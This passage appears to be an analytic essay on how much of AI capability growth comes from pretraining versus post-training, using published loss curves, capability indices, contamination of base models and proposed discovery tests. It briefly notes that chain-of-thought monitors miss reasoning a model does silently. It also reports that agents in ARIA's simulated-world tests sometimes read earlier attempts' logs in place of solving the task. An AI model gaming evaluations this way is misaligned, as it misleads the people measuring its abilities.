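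The gap between having an ability and using it is much wider on long tasks. Suppose a base model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, its tuned version gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. Over five steps, about the length of the search tasks that Zhai and colleagues used, the base model succeeds 59% of the time and the tuned model 95%. Over 100 steps, the base model succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts and the tuned model 37% of the time.

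Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true figures would be less extreme. But noticing mistakes seems to become more common with reinforcement learning, as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so allowing for it might not help the base model much. Repeated sampling also assumes that every attempt starts from the same place. That works for a mathematics problem, which an agent can try 256 times, but an agent can't start over after emailing a customer, so only a base model's first attempt counts for that kind of work.

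## How capability rose while pretraining loss barely moved

Outsiders can't run these tests on the base models behind the leading products. But in November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models back to GPT-3.5, and in December Anthropic responded with its own loss curve. The companies published these figures while debating whether to use loss as a limit on AI development, and the figures also provide a natural experiment on deployed models. If two products differ greatly in ability but their base models have the same loss, better text prediction probably doesn't explain the difference.

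### Nearly three flat years and a steep fall

On OpenAI's held-out code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. In thezvi's reading of the data, it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3, early in 2026. OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news, and it reports that a model at about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". It expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, where a model would give the correct next token an average probability of about 50%.

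Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses, plotted by release date and joined at February 2026. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the slower rate, the loss falls by about 0.08 in three and a half years, which is also the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, while at the faster rate it falls by more than that in seven months. The steeper line covers less than a year and only a few models, so the change in trend is more certain than its exact sevenfold size.

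Anthropic's curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, also falls over time. The two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height.

### Different scores at the same loss

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table takes each model's loss from *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, and adds the public scores from Epoch AI. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

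| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | As above | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | As above | 140 | 141.8 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the average probability of the correct token rose from 40.5% to 40.6%, while the capability score rose by 22 points, slightly more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI's scores are within about two points of Anthropic's for every model in the table, which matters because Anthropic might have had an interest in a version of the index that favoured its argument.

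The most likely explanation for such similar losses is that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 started from the same base model or closely related ones. If so, this is nearly a before-and-after comparison of post-training. Researchers have made such comparisons with small open models, but these models were among the strongest products of their time. The gain comes from longer answers as well as changed weights, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the mock mathematics competition showed how much length alone can matter.

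Open models provide a check because their developers say which base they used. DeepSeek built both DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base and released them less than a month apart. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B, one for ordinary instructions, which scores 139.0, and one for extended reasoning, which scores 144.8. These gains of about six points are much smaller than the 14 or 15 points between GPT-4o and o1, perhaps because the weaker model in each pair had more modern post-training than GPT-4o.

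Better pretraining also helped. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored nine or ten points higher on Epoch AI's scale without any reasoning training. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 and added about 13 points, if we use GPT-3.5 Turbo's score for the earlier model. At that rate, GPT-4.5 would have gained only four or five points. Each reduction may be worth more as the loss gets lower, as Branwen's remark about the last bits would suggest, but some of the gain may have come from GPT-4.5's newer post-training.

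Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's models rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2, while the base models' loss on the company's code barely fell. Someone who thinks post-training only brings out latent ability could argue that a base model with a loss of 0.90 had the ability to reach 153 all along. The loss figures don't rule this out, but they make it hard to argue that progress in these years came mainly from better pretraining.

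### The break in the capability trend

The timing of the speedup also suggests that post-training was responsible. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The non-reasoning models in that series, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, all had instruction tuning and RLHF, so 6 points a year isn't the rate for pretraining alone.

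Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall. Reasoning models began higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The paper warns that this comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, because companies increased reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power at answer time and trained them to write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

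The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where RLVR is easiest to apply. This is the pattern to expect if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too few to reveal a change in the trend.

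In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It dates the break in METR's measure, the length of task a model can complete, to October 2024, so the exact date is uncertain.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and still continues, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The same blogger signed the 2021 draft on the enthusiast's argument as nost. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later. The data are sparse, and other people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research. But if nostalgebraist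 is right, each company's progress sped up when it changed its post-training.

### Loss and capability in 2026

The pretraining loss and capability scores of OpenAI's models both improved in 2026. GPT-5.2 had scored 153 in December 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A defender of pretraining could call this period the first fair test of pretraining.

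But post-training changed too. These are finished models with reinforcement learning and tools, so their scores reflect everything that OpenAI changed. The capability trend also doesn't bend where the loss trend does. Epoch AI describes the rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 as linear, and that period includes more than a year of flat loss as well as the first months of the fall. OpenAI's own models show much the same pattern. They gained about 11 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2 and about 8 in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the second gain is equivalent to between 13 and 14 points a year. Each score is uncertain by a couple of points, so the true increase in pace could be zero or considerable, but it was almost certainly far smaller than the sevenfold change in the loss.

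One possible reason is that better pretraining made up for slowing gains from reinforcement learning, keeping total gains steady. Another is that the index's units are arbitrary, and a point near the top may represent a larger advance than one lower down. OpenAI's results on open mathematical problems favour the second explanation, since a standard benchmark gives no extra credit for a new theorem. But the model that produced them was presumably not a bare base model, and mathematics is one of the subjects where reinforcement learning works best.

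The loss on OpenAI's code also doesn't predict which subjects a model will be good at. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

It's also unclear that scale caused the fall. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That limit is about 320 times what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3, but far less than outsiders had estimated for frontier models. Better algorithms must have accounted for much of the improvement in those models. OpenAI may have taken a different approach, and it has not published the compute behind its loss series.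 If its improvement also came largely from better algorithms, the steep fall is good evidence that pretraining can still improve, but weaker evidence for the original claim that existing methods would keep improving if developers simply made the runs larger.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to separate the two influences statistically, using open models whose base versions anyone can test. His estimate that capability at a fixed loss improves 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier comes from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, adjusted it so that the choice of tokenizer wouldn't matter, and fitted this equation to the scores of the finished models:

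ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

The number c estimates how much higher a model scores than one released a year earlier whose base predicted text equally well. Ivanov found 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight reasoning models improved over the period. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores, but a close fit is easier to get with so few models.

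For several reasons, the estimate doesn't support the conclusion that post-training caused 52% of the progress and pretraining the other 48%.

The regression holds average loss fixed, but two base models with the same average loss can differ greatly. If a developer replaces some forum chatter in the pretraining data with mathematics, the new model may predict chatter a little worse and proofs a little better. Its average loss could stay the same even though it is a much better starting point for reasoning. The regression would then attribute its higher score to the release date, although the improvement came from pretraining. Mid-training can cause the opposite error. Training a "base" model on worked solutions may lower its loss, and the regression would then attribute the effect of these carefully chosen examples to pretraining.

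The release date is only a proxy for whatever else changed over those 18 months, including more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, copying from stronger models and more training aimed at the benchmarks in the index.

The two numbers in the ratio also describe different groups. The 6.9 comes from all 19 models and the 13.3 from the record-setters, so the remaining 48% is just what is left after dividing one by the other. To find pretraining's contribution, Ivanov would have to estimate how much the frontier models' loss fell and multiply that by b. Even that calculation would be valid only if the two contributions add up, and they probably don't, since RLVR can only reinforce solutions that the base model sometimes finds. If a better base model alone added 2 points, better reinforcement learning alone added 2, and both together added 10, whichever improvement a developer made second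 would appear to be worth 8.

Finally, all 19 models already had reasoning training, so the estimate leaves out the jump that came with its introduction. OpenAI's flat years include that jump, and nearly all of the 27 points in those years came at an almost constant loss. Such a share depends on what developers were improving at the time. Ivanov's result is still useful as a rough guide, and it suggests that a group of companies progressed at about half speed without better base models, if the pattern carries over to the closed models.

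### Answering without written reasoning

The clearest evidence that lower loss itself improves ability comes from tests in which a model must answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. When it writes out its reasoning, it can spread a problem over thousands of tokens and use its earlier steps as notes. Without written reasoning, it has to do all the intermediate steps internally before it produces the first word of the answer, so these tests remove much of what reasoning training adds.

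Pachocki and his co-authors at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that a lower base-model loss improves performance under this restriction. They studied this for safety reasons, since people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning will miss whatever it can work out silently. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence from several sources and also found a strong correlation between base-model loss and performance under the restriction.

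These results support the advocates of pretraining in a way that the overall scores can't. They suggest that a better predictor can carry out longer calculations internally, roughly as Branwen expected when he argued that a network would learn addition more easily than it would memorise sums. GPT-4o and o3 are consistent with this, since a similar loss would suggest a similar ability to answer immediately, and o3's advantage would come largely from using written steps well.

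Two things limit the evidence. First, draganover's correlation is for models that have had further training, so it doesn't describe base models. Second, Pachocki et al. found that some architecture changes also help. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once and so can do more calculation per token. Some of the apparent benefit of lower loss in the newest models could come from this kind of design.

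### Doubts about the loss figures

All this depends on whether a loss measured on one company's code is a fair measure of pretraining.

A change of tokenizer may have distorted the published losses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI switched to about 200,000 with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary splits the same file into fewer, longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. Suppose GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910, and the new tokenizer splits that file into 950 tokens. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 per token, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be an improvement of about 6%, almost none of which would show in the published series. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The switch could therefore explain some of the flatness between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not the similar losses of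 GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all came after it. Ivanov's adjustment removes the problem from his estimate.

OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data. The small sample is less of a problem because every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy sample would lower all the losses together. The difference between 0.904 and 0.902 is not meaningful in itself, but the argument requires only that it be small.

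The use of code to measure loss is a more serious concern. OpenAI's staff called their codebase "a very good held out" test in the notes on *GPT 4.5* because they know it isn't on the internet for a model to memorise. But the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train on more code than earlier ones, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov's data partly address this objection. He measured loss on nine sets of web text, code and other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that the results for the three kinds of text correlate strongly, so models that predict code well tend to predict the other two well. These were open models, however, and OpenAI may have changed its mix of data more sharply than their developers did.

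Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but allows is possible. If the graph exaggerates the steep fall, pretraining contributed less to the rise in capability in 2026 than it appears, which would extend the pattern of the flat years. If the flat stretch is wrong, OpenAI's base models were improving all along, and post-training accounts for less of the 27 points. Neither error would affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, provided they share a base.

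Another objection is that, even if the figures are right, OpenAI's loss may have stayed flat because its large pretraining runs went badly. In that case, the flat years show how far post-training can go without better pretraining, but not how far better pretraining would have gone. Some evidence supports this. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written in late 2024, noted that OpenAI was charging $200 a month for its most powerful version of o1 but had not put Orion, its large new model, on sale at any price. Anthropic had also held back Claude 3.5 Opus. The article argued that customers would have paid for a dramatically better large model if either company had one. A year later, unconfirmed press reports described faults in a new OpenAI pretraining run that the company was still working to fix.

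This objection is largely right. It weakens Marcus's case because the steep fall in loss in 2026 makes the earlier stall look like an engineering problem, or a gap between good ideas, rather than a permanent limit. But it doesn't support the claim that pretraining drove progress during the stall.

Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. He grants that it is a good research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be just after pretraining, but he argues that it gives only a lower bound on ability. A model with a low loss will be capable of certain things, while a model with a higher loss may be capable of much more after enough reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. oaoage reports that companies could also deliberately raise a model's loss, by changing the training or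 the format of the test, without making the model any weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite loss on any text containing that letter, however able it is otherwise.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that OpenAI's Pachocki had himself named, including that loss doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. That is a serious defect if the goal is to cap the abilities of finished models, but it is the reason to use loss when studying what pretraining contributed, because a measure that also rose with reinforcement learning couldn't separate its effect from pretraining's.

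Larsen and colleagues go further than Kaplan. They think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They think such a researcher could then most likely build still more capable systems, even under a cap on loss. This is their judgement, and they have no experiment to support it. Pachocki, by contrast, expects the next large advances to come as the loss falls towards 0.7.

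## What a fair test of pretraining alone would need

The direct way to find out what pretraining can do is to give a large base model real work. The model must have had only pretraining, though, and many recent base models don't meet that condition because their developers now include in the pretraining data much of what used to be introduced after pretraining.

### Answers in the pretraining data

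Some chatbot output gets into pretraining data by accident, because people publish their conversations with chatbots and crawlers collect those pages. DeepSeek's base model picked up answers from OpenAI's models this way.

Developers add other material on purpose. An early example is phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5's developers chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text from them. Only 6 billion of the 27 billion training tokens were not synthetic, and all of those were code.

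A newer method has a model rewrite real web pages. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), one small model trained on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus a rewritten copy, while the baseline model trained on the original text twice. Both used the same source documents, so any difference came from the rewriting.

Rewriting can also turn an article into questions and answers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) lists that conversion among the methods used to generate about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text. A network trained on many articles in this form has had something close to instruction tuning, although no list of its training stages would include it.

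Mid-training blurs the boundary further. Olmo 3 Base got its instruction data in a separate mid-training stage, but some developers include similar material in pretraining. *Think Twice* (2026), which describes the Metis-1.6 models, counts 805 billion tokens as pretraining, and the last 5% include formal proofs and competition mathematics. So a rule banning mid-training by name would accomplish little.

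Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a way to detect some of this from outside. They gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and had another model judge whether each response was an answer or just a continuation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the paper calls it "a nearly pure base model", though that description fits its behaviour better than its training data.

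They also scored two Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics on five benchmarks, changing only what surrounded the question.

| Text around the question | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Template used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Nothing | 33.1% | 38.2% |

An ordinary base model should do better with solved examples in its prompt, but these two did at least 60% better without them. Their developers had included a chat model's question-and-answer pairs in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on each question and its answer as one continuous passage. If so, their training had already included the format of the test.

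This weakens some of the evidence for latent ability. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table is the one that power sampling greatly improved, and most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested were also from the Qwen2.5 family. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the ability of Qwen2.5 base models to follow instructions to synthetic pretraining data. The experiments still show how little reinforcement learning added to these models, but they are weaker evidence that the ability came from ordinary text.

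Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt named the general problem in a 2024 paper, *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*. Even without copying any benchmark questions, a developer can add thousands of multiple-choice science questions to the training data, and the next model will score higher on multiple-choice science even if it knows no more science. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, cite the paper as evidence that such changes in training data over time can inflate base models' scores. One remedy is to give every model the same short training on the task before comparing them. That works for ranking models, but not for measuring what a model can do with no further training.

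### Cleaner base models

Microsoft AI pretrained the base of MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text and filtered out the AI-written pages it could find. When it used a language model to clean up documents, that model could keep or delete passages but not add any.

The result still isn't plain pretraining. Mid-training added another 3.55 trillion tokens, 12% as many as pretraining, compared with under 2% for Olmo 3. The text came from the same collection, but mathematics, science and engineering rose from 21% of the mixture to 35%. Microsoft AI had also chosen the pretraining mixture by training smaller models on many candidate mixtures and measuring how well each model predicted a set of held-out texts. The network never trained on those texts, but they influenced the choice of its training data. They included specially commissioned solutions to advanced mathematics problems,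 and conversations between people and earlier AI models.

Benchmarks also leaked into the training data. Nearly every public benchmark has many copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, often with solutions, and Microsoft AI noticed that adding coding data could raise scores on obscure general knowledge. It removed the benchmark material it could detect and relied on private tests.

Arcee AI, an American start-up, released a checkpoint called TrueBase for people who want to study pretraining. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* states that most "base" releases include some instruction data, but that TrueBase doesn't. TrueBase is a snapshot, taken after the first 10 trillion training tokens, of a model with 398 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. According to VentureBeat, developers typically add instruction data in the second and third phases of pretraining, which TrueBase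 skipped.

But the full 20-trillion-token collection behind the model contains over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, and the technical report describes the three phases as the same mixture with more mathematics and code towards the end. If the synthetic text was spread evenly, TrueBase was trained on about 4 trillion tokens of it, including web pages that a model had turned into questions and answers. "No instruction data" therefore does not rule out synthetic questions and answers.

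TrueBase is also small by the standards of 2026. Its training took about 7.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about two and a half times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Training also stopped before the annealing stage, in which developers gradually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Models trained without that stage usually perform somewhat worse, so TrueBase is probably weaker than a model trained on the same data could be.

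Training only on old text is the surest way to keep chatbot output out of the pretraining data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) pretrained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and compute on recent web text. The old-text model did about as well as the twin on basic language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

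Much of the remaining gap may come from bad scans. Models trained on old books transcribed by ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Old text is free of modern material, but its scans can introduce many errors. Talkie also used only about a fifteenth of GPT-3's compute.

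### Whether better data counts as scaling

Strict rules about data could also exclude much of the recent progress in pretraining. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 recipe came from OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. By 2025, text collections drew on scrapes of the whole web and used classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

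Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss. With 10^19 operations of training, the improvement in data was worth 12.0 times as much compute, meaning that training on the 2019 text would take twelve times the compute to reach the same score. The improvement in model recipes was worth 3.7 times as much compute. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth about 44 times as much.

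GPT-3's training run was about 31,000 times larger than these, so the result may not carry over. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can absorb mediocre text and would otherwise have to train on the good text dozens of times. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large runs possible, which small runs can't measure. They didn't test synthetic data. A classifier that favours text resembling exam questions would also raise scores on exam questions, so some of the factor of 12 may come from training on the test task.

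Amodei would count better data as scaling, since his list of what matters includes data quality and breadth. The enthusiast's argument is harder to extend to better data, because its first step is that more data and computing power lower loss without new ideas, and a trained filter is a new idea, if a modest one. Sutskever's remark that pretraining simply used all the data also no longer fits a run like Microsoft AI's, which repeated its mathematics text more than five times on average and used only about half of its general web text.

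A fair test could reasonably allow developers to select training text but not to write it. A network trained on text with the spam filtered out still learns from what people happened to write for one another, which is what Branwen's pretraining thesis was about. Commissioning a million solutions to the kind of problem in the test is teaching, even if the network learns from them by predicting the next token. Filters tuned on similar problems fall between the two, but a strict test should exclude them because a success could reflect the tuning.

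### Choosing what to compare

Even with a suitable base model, the result depends on the comparison. The simplest design changes no weights and allows only a prompt. With one attempt per task, it tests the standalone claim that a prompted base model is a general intelligence. Defenders of pretraining would object that a failure may only mean the prompt was bad, since a sensible-looking prompt produced the zero in the table of Qwen scores. Critics would object to long prompts, because whoever writes twenty solved examples has done part of the model's work.

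Zhang, Jin and colleagues analysed thousands of open models and found that the choice of task also matters. With the same pretraining compute, base models came close to the best post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but fell far short on difficult mathematics and instruction following. Larger base models also quite often scored lower than smaller ones, while the best post-trained scores rose much more steadily with compute. Testing a single prompted base model could therefore be misleading about the effect of scale.

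Another design gives two models the same total training compute. One gets ordinary pretraining and post-training, while all of the other's compute goes to pretraining. This tests whether pretraining alone is the best use of the money, which is the issue when Marcus argues from what companies did. Defenders of the claim would object that pretraining can be sufficient without being the cheapest option.

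Pretraining alone can hardly win a comparison at equal total compute when post-training uses little of it. InstructGPT's extra training took 1.6% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. If loss falls by 3% each time pretraining compute doubles, using that extra compute for more pretraining would have lowered the loss by about 0.07%, which no customer would have noticed. The comparison is more interesting when a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but then the pretraining-only model may run short of text. Microsoft AI allowed at most eight passes over any data set, and a run twice as long with the same mixture would need more than ten passes over the mathematics data.

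Critics would want a fair test to account for the models that generate synthetic data. If a model with 8 billion parameters generated the 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, generation alone took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, a tenth of what Trinity's pretraining required. Training that model took additional compute and may have involved reinforcement learning.

A fairer comparison for a reasoning model might give both models the same amount of text to generate. If the reasoning model writes 32,000 tokens for one answer and the base model's solutions average 1,000, the base model gets 32 attempts. This tests the latent-ability claim by showing whether the reasoning model's advantage comes from more than extra length. The test also needs a rule for choosing among the 32 attempts. If a checker picks out the correct one, critics will object that the checker did the difficult part.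 Defenders will object to choosing the most common answer, because voting throws away correct answers, as the pass@k experiments showed. They could add that 32 separate attempts are worth less than one long one, because later attempts can't build on earlier ones.

### Limiting the information added

The remaining design limits how much information anyone may add after pretraining. The background is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on LIMA, an instruction-tuned model. They held that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Their evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model good at following instructions. In 2024, Lin and colleagues got a similar effect without changing any weights, using a careful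 prompt that explained the task and gave a few examples.

Critics replied that scores on many tasks keep improving with far more training than this. It was hard to say who was right, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a length:

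C(T at score δ, given θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the weights θ

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra weights, and its length in bits is the amount of information added. Standard software libraries don't count toward the length. Any text in the program is compressed using the model's predictions, so a token to which the model assigns a probability of one in four adds two bits, while one with a probability close to one adds almost none. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it.

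For several tasks the additions were tiny. The base models in the experiment scored less than 30% by themselves on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, or about ninety words of English) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of the experiments on models from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training, so these results are cleaner evidence for latent ability than the Qwen results.

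A base model could need a much longer program to reach its best score. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its highest arithmetic score of 58.4%. Its post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely raised its score. Olmo 3 showed the same pattern. However, both models' post-training had included the training data for this benchmark. All these lengths are upper limits, because no one can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

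Counting bits deals with nost's worry about researchers who try dozens of prompts and keep the best. Choosing one prompt out of 64 adds at most 6 bits, because six yes-or-no decisions are enough to pick it out, and the count for the prompt's length already includes those bits.

But the measure ignores how long a program runs. The rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaZero became superhuman by playing itself for a very long time. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could also add a lot of ability with few bits. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts had earned only a right-or-wrong mark, the marks would have carried at most about 660 kilobytes of information. Even with the code and the questions included, the total would be very small compared with the model. The training clearly made a real difference, so a test that limits bits also needs to limit computing power.

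With both limits, this design tests a refutable version of the latent-ability claim, because it specifies a score and how much adaptation is allowed to reach it. Defenders could still object that any particular limit is arbitrary, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose one. Critics could answer that if 545 bytes turn a useless product into a useful one, the user still needs those bytes.

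### What the 1911 test would isolate

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, so that it couldn't have read about general relativity, and seeing whether it could derive the theory as Einstein did in 1915. He would call a system that succeeded AGI.

Hassabis's test would distinguish discovery from recall, which no test on present-day physics can do for a model that has read present-day textbooks. But it wouldn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, because it limits what the system knows and not how it is trained. A model that had spent months on reinforcement learning with the physics problems of 1911 would still qualify.

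It also would not test scale. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, while Microsoft AI used 30 trillion. A failure would mean little, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory, despite having general intelligence. Success would be impressive, but the prompts would need careful inspection. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that connects gravity with acceleration, so the 1911 library contains the starting point, and a helpful questioner could supply much of the rest.

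Researchers have tried smaller versions. The Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes how Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and told it about physical effects that people could already observe. Given the photoelectric effect, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Hla even gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model mostly just imitated the language of old physics.

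Keeping later knowledge out of the model is difficult. Levine and colleagues found that talkie knew some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. Post-training makes this worse, because Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after that training. A base model therefore suits this kind of test better than a finished assistant. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a cutoff close to the date Hassabis chose.

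Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that any language model could pass. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) argues that physicists had too little data for general relativity to emerge as a pattern in it, so Einstein had to leap to new axioms. Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of that leap. If he is right, the 1911 test would measure the one step that more pretraining can't improve. But "structurally incapable" is a strong claim about a technology changing this fast. Four months after the paper, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature.

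*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other known scientific breakthroughs, so that a verdict wouldn't depend on a single theory. An invented world with hidden rules avoids the problem of dates, because no existing text contains the answer. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds like this and keeps the simulator, tools, scoring and time limit the same for each agent. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes looked through earlier attempts instead of working out the rules.

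A more modest experiment with talkie's family of models comes closer to isolating what pretraining contributes. Levine and colleagues gave models trained only on text from 1930 or earlier a few example Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. One model, given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters forwards, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size and remained far below that of models trained on the web.

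### A protocol that could pass or fail

The following protocol tests the standalone claim, and a second part tests the latent-ability claim. Others might reasonably choose different numbers, but defenders and critics would have to agree on them before training starts.

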